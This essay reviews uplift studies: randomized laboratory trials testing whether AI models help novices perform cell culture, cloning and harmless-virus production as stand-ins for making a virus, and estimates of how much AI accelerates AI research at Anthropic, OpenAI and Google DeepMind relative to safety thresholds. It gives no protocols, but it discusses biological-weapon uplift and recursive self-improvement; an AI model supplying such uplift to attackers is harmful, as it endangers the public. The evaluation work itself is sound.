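In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates do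 not show what novices could do alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible virology protocol as those with only the internet. It also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but comparing this result with other trials would require knowing how many similar novices succeed without AI.

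### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the long trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to have the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet with AI blocked. The models ran without safety filters.

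Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety. Three core tasks, done with low-risk materials, stood in for the work of making a virus: cell culture (keeping living cells growing over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and producing a harmless virus. The table gives the success rates from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

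| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row, the trial's main measure, represents four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture comes close.

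AI users did progress faster in some respects. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the trial. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounts for this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task.

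So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time.

The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. For a typical task of this kind, their model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range allows for some harm or a substantial benefit, but a fourfold gain is unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, even though one fewer person completed all three with AI than without it. The estimate is above 1 because the model treats each task as evidence about the others, and the AI group did better on most of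 them.

### Why forecasts from short tests would have been too high

Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by the factor of 3.5 from the computer-based tests would have given a forecast of 23% for the AI group, more than four times the actual rate.

Real forecasters made a similar error. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. They greatly overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks, but the ratio of their two forecasts, 1.33, was almost exactly what the pooled model later estimated for AI's effect.

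Statistical noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the computer-based tests and the laboratory trial. The interval around 4.16 runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted into a ratio of success rates, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Model version also explains little of the difference, because both studies used models from the same period, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

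Hands-on skill is an obvious candidate. The research group Epoch AI has suggested that written evaluations may miss physical bottlenecks. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

But the results for individual tasks do not fit this explanation well. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture hard because it depends on skills usually learned from a mentor. More than half the internet group managed it anyway, and AI seemed to help most on this task. AI made no visible difference to molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which a written test could also ask about. The models often got this choice wrong, so people with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order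 the right ones.

A better explanation may be that a laboratory task requires many correct steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting each of ten steps right from 80% to 85%. The chance of getting all ten right then rises from 11% to 20%. But if the model also gives confident but wrong advice on one step, cutting the chance there to 45%, the chance of getting all ten right falls back to about 10%. A test that scored each step separately would still show an improvement on nine of them.

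Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI in only one set of tests, where they had given everyone the scientific paper containing the key information. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. AI may therefore have helped on the other tests largely by finding information, much of which people with eight weeks and an internet connection can find themselves. This result is uncertain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

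### Whether novices got the most out of AI

Users may also have failed to get all the useful information the models could provide, a problem researchers running these trials have raised. On two sets of tests in the computer-based study, AI models working alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices using AI scored 25% and 42%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is a natural way to ask what went wrong with an experiment.

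This could explain why both studies found less uplift than the models could provide. But it could explain why the laboratory trial found so much less than the other study only if novices are worse at using AI in a laboratory than at a desk. They may well be, because in a laboratory they have to describe what they see and then act on the reply, while at a desk they can copy an answer.

The laboratory trial lasted 156 hours, long enough for people to improve at using AI, but there is little sign in its data that they did. The AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that AI was helping them, though the harder tasks came later and people are poor judges of how much AI helps. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but using AI more does not mean using it well, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

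Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have gained more, and suggest more training in future trials. They also barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions or asking other people for help, both of which a determined person would do with or without AI.

### Novices, experts and newer models

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with biological training knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a better model before novices do. On this view, if we wait for novices to succeed in trials, the warning will come too late. Past attackers have included people with scientific training, such as members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. A counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in what novices can do could add more potential attackers.

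The critics are right that a weak result for novices does not show that AI gives experts little help. The trial with PhD biologists is more relevant, but it ended with a written protocol rather than laboratory work. A laboratory trial with experts might not need eight weeks, because they would already have the manual skills that the novices spent much of that time learning. But experts differ greatly, so researchers would need to recruit many of them or test each one both with and without AI.

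Critics also point out that the models were out of date when the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that the latest AI could do. Anthropic's assessments have changed since. In June 2026, it judged that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, it said that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence for its current models was no longer certain, the radio station WDBO reported.

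These judgements concern trained or well-funded people, so we cannot infer from them the result of a repeat of the novice trial. Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the 2025 results and then asked them to forecast a repeat. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The forecasters had already overestimated AI's effect once, so they may now be too cautious.

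### What the trial's staff learned

Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, described its lessons in a post for METR (2026). A trial takes many weeks, while a company may have only days between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore suggests an in-depth trial about every six months, to check whether faster tests of each new model are still a good guide. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model for anyone to download.

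The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a leading set of biology test questions. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Trials with experts will be even harder, because success in original research is difficult to define. Righetti wants teams to start piloting such trials now, and wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

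After watching people use AI for eight weeks, Righetti does not know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. They may underestimate it because participants are slow to learn how to use AI, which is the practice argument again, and because other companies can take months to build useful tools around a new model.

### Counting successes or describing what people do

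Drawing on their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a result, make little sense for this kind of study. People vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail what people do at each stage, including their mistakes and how they use the AI.

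While the researchers were preparing the pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would show that these volunteers failed, but not that the advice about equipment was the cause. Knowing the cause helps a forecaster judge whether a newer model would remove the problem. In this case, the problem largely disappeared when the researchers switched to a text-based model.

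Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, not to give up on measuring the effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, but companies that tie safeguards to a model's test results need one, or at least an estimate of the effect's size. Observers who watch only a few people may also credit AI with what those people would have done without it.

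Their rule for choosing the number of participants also has a weakness. They suggest at least 100 people in the AI group if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, to catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. But if each of 100 people has a 1% chance of success, there is still a 37% chance that none of them succeeds.

Hong and colleagues show that researchers can test a main result chosen in advance and also record people's steps, searches and conversations with AI. The records revealed the trouble with DNA fragments. Without the comparison group, readers might have credited AI with every success in the AI group.

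### More time can move the result either way

The computer-based study and the laboratory trial differed in more than length, so the fall from 3.5 to 1.42 can't be attributed to the longer trial. The computer-based study scored answers, while the laboratory trial scored physical results. Many participants in the computer-based study could program, and some had evaluated AI models before. The short laboratory trials are closer in subject to the long one, but they used older models and easier tasks, and the one at Los Alamos let staff help.

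Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems, because the people, task and models stay much the same. At Los Alamos, the AI group had three successes to the internet group's one after the first attempt, and four to three after the second. The ratio fell from 3 to 1.33 because more of the internet group had yet to succeed and could still gain from a second attempt. With only ten people this could easily be luck, but it shows how extra time can shrink a measured benefit. In the computer-based study, extra time increased the benefit. On most sets of tests, people with AI improved their answers as they kept working, while the scores of people without it hardly changed.

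The measured effect of AI on success depends partly on when the trial ends. Suppose everyone with AI masters a task on day 20 and everyone without it on day 26. If the trial ends on day 23, everyone with AI has succeeded and no one without it has. If it ends on day 30, everyone in both groups has succeeded, so the success rates show no effect, although AI saved six days in both cases.

Cell culture in the eight-week trial may have been partly like this, since AI users finished sooner but much of the internet group also finished. On the harder tasks, most people in both groups ran out of time. The AI group had usually got further, and a few more weeks might have either widened the gap or let the internet group catch up.

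## What the error does to estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build better ones, so a forecast of AI progress needs an estimate of how much this speeds them up. If a company makes two years' progress in one year, it also gets its next model sooner, and that model may speed up the work again. A forecaster might take the estimate from an uplift session such as METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, but it takes several steps to get from the speedup on a task to the speedup of a whole laboratory.

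### From one task to a whole laboratory

The first step converts a coding speedup into an increase in a researcher's total output. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it three times as fast. Under the elasticity formula given earlier, with σ at 1, the researcher's output rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

The second step brings in computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and faster coding doesn't give them more chips to train on. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI research and development is roughly

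pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour and compute are both measured as multiples of what the laboratory had before. In Kwa's worked case, research labour rises 2.83-fold and compute stays the same, so the pace of research is multiplied by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour. For the researcher above, coding three times as fast multiplies research labour by 1.73, which speeds up the laboratory by 35%.

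More labour here means faster researchers, not more of them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate with each other.

Cotra adds a third step. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently researchers use that power. These two factors multiply, so their growth rates add. If half of past progress came from bigger training runs, and those keep growing at the old rate, research has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If only a third came from bigger runs, research has to go 2.5 times as fast.

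Cotra allows for a research speedup of two to three times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that keeping up the doubled pace now takes about ten times the labour.

Doubling the pace therefore takes 3.5 times the labour by one calculation and about ten times by the other. The difference is just as important when estimating faster progress from a speedup measured in a session. If half of progress comes from bigger training runs, a threefold gain in coding speed makes progress 16% faster under Cotra's first two assumptions, less than half of the 35% above.

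### Time savings in records of real work

Researchers can avoid sessions by studying work that people have already done with AI. The METR analysis that found time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold used 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, which seven technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a shortened version of each record and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

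METR called the results a soft upper bound for several reasons. In a check against 34 human estimates, the AI model's time estimates were usually longer. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that about 3.5 of them, accounting for 47% of the estimated time, would not have existed without AI. People also use Claude Code for only part of the day, and mainly for work where they expect it to help.

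The records also suggest that sessions can understate the gain if they keep people from running several agents at once. The person with the largest time savings averaged more than two agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's first trial gave developers little chance to do this because they did one task at a time. METR could not tell whether running several agents caused the larger savings, and the extra tasks may have been worth less.

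### What people say they gain

Surveys cost even less to run. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

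This gap makes a large difference to a forecast. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra computing power, a threefold gain in labour speeds up a laboratory by 83%, but a 1.4-fold gain speeds it up by only 20%. The value figures are closer to what a forecast needs, because people with AI take on quick jobs they would not otherwise think worth doing.

Even the value figures are probably too high. Respondents said that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. The two groups did different work, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that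 both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

Experiments on much simpler tasks found the same bias. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng et al., 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as arithmetic or correcting a sentence. People predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but a separate group that did the tasks saved only 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected, largely because of the time spent writing requests. Using AI did not correct the bias, since people who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than those who had done them alone to think AI was faster.

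People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. In the Copilot experiment, users guessed a 35% gain, well below the measured effect. A forecaster therefore can't correct a survey by dividing every answer by the same number.

Surveys inside AI companies have the same problems and often have fewer respondents. According to METR, Anthropic's surveys for two of its models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a later one was a Slack poll of 130 people. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's surveys provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Kwa reports that in March 2026 Anthropic staff put their median gain in output at four times. By November they were informally reporting about twelve times, according to Cotra, who notes that this roughly matches the tenfold estimate. This is weak support for that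 estimate, since informal reports could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Working back from eight times as much code

Kwa's estimate starts from what people produced. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ is 1, the researcher's total output has risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

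A session would instead measure how much faster people code. The two kinds of evidence look similar, but an eightfold increase in coding speed and an eightfold increase in code lead to different estimates of a researcher's total gain:

| σ | Gain if coding is 8 times as fast | Gain if people produce 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 |

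The last column hardly changes because the amount of code also depends on how people choose to spend their time. If σ is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, so researchers cut coding to about 17% of their day. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must write it 23 times as fast, and the time they free goes into the rest of their research. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of the day coding, so they need to write only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount. The overall gain is about the same size in both cases, but it comes mostly from freed time when σ is 0.5 and mostly from extra code when σ is 2.

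The two cases agree so closely partly by luck. Kwa shows that σ matters least when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. For a twentyfold rise, the same formulas would give a gain of 3.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6.0 if σ is 2.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. Kwa assumes half, which is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, but says he is very unsure. With σ at 1, a share of 30% would lower the gain from 2.83 to 1.87, and a share of 70% would raise it to 4.29.

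The code itself may also have changed. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code more than important code. Adjusting for this alone lowers the estimated gain to between 2.33 and 2.66, and adjusting for wordiness as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

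But AI probably helps with more than code. If it makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

The GitHub data from Demirer, Musolff and Yang are a reason for more caution. Those developers wrote roughly 17 times as many lines of code. If they also had spent half their time coding, the same method would give a total gain of √17, or about 4.1 times, but they published only 30% more releases. Even allowing for the weaknesses of those figures, much of the extra code was probably worth little. Kwa's method assumes that Anthropic's researchers choose better what code to write, which may be true.

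### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

A laboratory's actual progress is the closest measure to what forecasters need, because it already includes the effects of practice, bottlenecks and computing power. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. On 5 November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

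According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

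METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Under Greenblatt's exponents, that implies a rise in research labour of about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate. If half of past progress came from training runs, adding Cotra's step for them makes the rise about fivefold.

Readers have to take the figure of 80% largely on trust, because they cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than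 one way. There is some reason to trust METR's judgement, since it took no payment from Anthropic and was allowed to disclose that the redactions affected its findings.

Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, rather than because of AI assistance. This explanation fits the public data fairly well. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the change in late 2025. The main open question is why progress has stayed fast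 since then, and the evidence on that is mostly redacted.

If METR is right about the cause, its finding also bears on the exponents in the second step. Greenblatt's formula sets no limit on how far labour can make up for scarce computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, with the same starting weights, 2.83 times the labour would multiply the pace by only 1.55, and no amount of labour could multiply it by more than 2.2. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a laboratory that has roughly doubled its pace through extra labour cannot be as short of computing power as some economists had supposed, though the shortage might still begin to limit the pace later.

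### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Most of what OpenAI has published about how its researchers use AI describes activity. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents were doing more than three days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. If this is treated as a fourfold increase in labour, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace 2.1 times as fast. But an agent's day may be worth much less than a researcher's, and agents working alongside people are not the same as people working faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

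A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a model after training. A session on monitoring would therefore suggest a much larger gain than one on inference code, even with the same model and people.

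*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have relied too much on tidy tasks. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times those Google saw. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the benchmarks and the companies use different tasks and different standards of success. But ratios this large suggest that estimates based on short, clearly specified tasks, like those in most uplift sessions, can badly overstate what AI does in a laboratory.

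Google DeepMind has reported the least acceleration. In October 2026 it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

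Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior executives, was more positive in an interview published on 29 November, describing AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer work, or gains that were real but too small to show up in the index. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because a measured index is better evidence than an executive's general remark.

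Google's result and METR's can both be right. Laboratories differ in how much computing power they have per researcher, and Anthropic may have been catching up. But AI writes much of the code at both Google and Anthropic, so the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how fast a laboratory's models are improving.

### How far a wrong session figure moves a forecast

Suppose a session finds that AI speeds up coding by a factor of 3. The true factor might be 6 if researchers improve with practice and learn to run several agents at once, or 1.5 if the session used tasks unusually well suited to AI or left out the time needed to check the code. The table applies the first two steps to all three figures, assuming that coding takes half of researchers' time and computing power stays the same.

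| True coding speed-up | Laboratory's pace, σ = 0.25 | Laboratory's pace, σ = 1 | Laboratory's pace, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.99 |

With σ at 1, a twofold error in the session's figure changes the laboratory's pace by only 21%. Halving the share of time spent coding reduces the error, as does giving computing power half of the formula's weight. If the session's speed-up of 3 is correct, research that would have taken 24 months without AI takes about 17.7 months. If the true speed-up is 6, the research takes 14.7 months and the forecast is three months too late. The forecast is nearly four months too early if the true speed-up is 1.5, because the research then takes 21.5 months.

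A forecaster who skips the steps and assumes that the whole laboratory speeds up threefold, as coding did in the session, makes a much larger mistake. The resulting forecast is eight months, which is almost ten months too early even though the session measured the coding speedup correctly.

Assuming that the coding speed-up stays fixed can also distort a forecast more than measuring it badly. Suppose that each quarter of the 24 months' work produces a new model that doubles the speed-up, slightly more than the 1.8-fold gain METR's pilot found from replacing one model with another. The work then takes 13.6 months. A forecaster who measured the initial threefold speed-up perfectly but assumed that it would stay constant would predict a finish four months too late.

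Recent forecasts seem to have been too low. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), while METR's figures for Anthropic imply about 1.7 times. A forecaster who relied on METR's first trial would have been further off. But a low forecast would have fit Google DeepMind's steady progress, so the direction of the error depends on the laboratory.

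A 21% error matters more when a company has to act at a fixed threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. If 1.97 were 2% too low, the true figure would be above the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had already plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

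## Longer trials or better short ones: what would settle the question

A company deciding whether a new model has crossed a safety threshold usually needs an answer within weeks. For example, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). METR's evaluation had no human participants, but ten days would be enough time for a set of eight-hour uplift sessions, though not for a trial lasting months.

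Short sessions have other advantages. An AI provider is unlikely to change a model partway through a session, and researchers can check that nobody in the control group opens another AI tool. People who refuse to give up AI for months may agree to do so for an afternoon. After refusals undermined its second trial, METR (2026) listed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, among its options.

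Short sessions are also cheap. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes studies costing $10,000 each. Using experts in a valuable field might cost ten times as much, but the $1.9 million spent on the eight-week biology trial would still have paid for 19 such studies. Part of the saving comes from estimating how long each task would take without AI instead of measuring it, so any error in those estimates leads to an error in the result.

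For the price of one long trial, researchers could run many short ones covering different kinds of work. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses METR's first trial on the assumption that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, results from repeated trials could range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if AI did not improve. One long trial would cover only one setting. But a hundred short sessions with beginners would all share the same error, because none would include a practised user.

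### What cancels when both groups use AI

The strongest defence of short sessions applies to comparisons between two models, such as METR's pilot. Let s be the session speed-up over working without AI, and suppose that practice and everything else the session leaves out would eventually multiply it by k, whichever model people use. Then

eventual gain from the new model = (k × s_new) ÷ (k × s_old) = s_new ÷ s_old

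Because k cancels, researchers don't need to know its value. If this held for METR's pilot, the 1.8-fold gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 would apply to practised users as well as to people on their first day.

The cancellation fails when k differs between the models, which is likely when the newer one changes how people work. If the newer model can work alone for hours, users may start to delegate whole tasks and run several agents at once, so they have more to learn than users of the older model. If k is 1.3 for the old model and 1.6 for the new one, the 1.8 becomes 1.8 × 1.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.2. A newer model could also need less skilful instructions, leaving users with less to learn. If its k were only 1.1, the eventual gain would be about 1.5.

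Work that AI doesn't speed up fails to cancel for a different reason. It adds a fixed amount of time instead of multiplying the total. Suppose the task in the session takes up half of a job's original time, the old model doubles the task's speed, and the new one makes it 3.6 times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of its original time with the old model and 0.5 + 0.14 = 0.64 with the new one. Switching models speeds up the job by a factor of 0.75 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.17, even though the session correctly measured 1.8 for the task. So the cancellation is a better reply to the practice argument than to the bottleneck argument.

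Forecasters could link a series of comparisons, each between a model and its successor, and track progress for years without asking anyone to work without AI. But errors would compound. If each comparison overstated the gain by 10%, five in a row would overstate the total gain by 61%.

### What can go wrong over several months

Models now change faster than a long trial can finish. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, followed 12 weeks later by its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 and about ten weeks after that by its evaluation of Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. A six-month trial that started in June and let people use the latest version would have studied three models.

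Short sessions reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR published its pilot with Fable 5 on 30 November, after Anthropic had produced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

Paskov and colleagues point out that how much a model update during a trial damages the results depends on who gets it. If everyone in the AI group gets it at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it estimates the effect of a changing series of models. If only some of them get it, the AI group no longer receives the same treatment. The provider can prevent this by keeping one fixed version available until the trial ends. Researchers can then isolate the effect of practice, but they learn about a model that most people have stopped using, and participants may resent being stuck with it.

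People in the control group can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people who don't receive the drug usually can't get hold of it. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes without AI and 60 with it, a true speed-up of 2. If people in the control group secretly use AI on 30% of their tasks, their average falls to 102 minutes and the measured speed-up falls to 1.7. Interviewees suggested using restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. These measures are much easier to enforce for a day than for half a year.

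Long trials also lose participants, and the loss can bias the result in either direction. If the weakest people in the control group leave, those who remain are more skilled, which makes AI look less useful than it is. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, discussed below, gives this example but gets the direction wrong.) If people in the control group stay but get discouraged and stop trying, AI looks more useful than it is.

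### Practising before the test

The most direct way to measure the speed-up AI gives practised users is to have people practise with it until they stop improving, then run the session. The control group has to practise the same tasks without AI. Otherwise, the measured speed-up will include gains from learning the tasks as well as from learning the tool.

Researchers would need a rule for deciding when improvement has stopped. They could, for example, end practice when the average time for five tasks is less than 5% below the average for the previous five. On the exponential curve in the earlier invented example, this rule ends practice after 15 tasks and gives the correct speed-up of 1.1. On the power curve, it ends practice after 20 tasks, when the speed-up is 1.38, short of the eventual 2. A test at that point would still be much closer to the eventual value than the first-day result of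 0.8, but it would give only a lower limit on the speed-up the slow learner could achieve.

Those 20 tasks take about 34 hours, which would just fit into ten business days with a one-day test at the end. At the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial, practice for 50 AI users would cost about $84,000, and the control group's practice would cost more. That is expensive for a session but cheap for a long trial. This design can't show what people discover over a year of varied work, and people may learn different things from a week of doing similar tasks all day than from the same hours spread over three months.

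### Phased roll-outs

Companies usually introduce a new tool in stages. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that academics had made too little use of these staged rollouts, since adding an experiment to one costs little extra.

Suppose a company gives an AI tool to a third of its teams in January, another third in April and the rest in July, in random order. Until July, the last group provides a comparison without AI. In July, every team uses the same model, but one group has had six months' experience, another three months' and the last none. If the January teams then finish 12% more work than the July teams, better models can't explain the difference, because every team has the same one, and enthusiasm for AI can't explain it either, because the order was random. Such a trial would avoid the main weakness of both the study of the company that ordered a doubling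 and the *Economic Index*.

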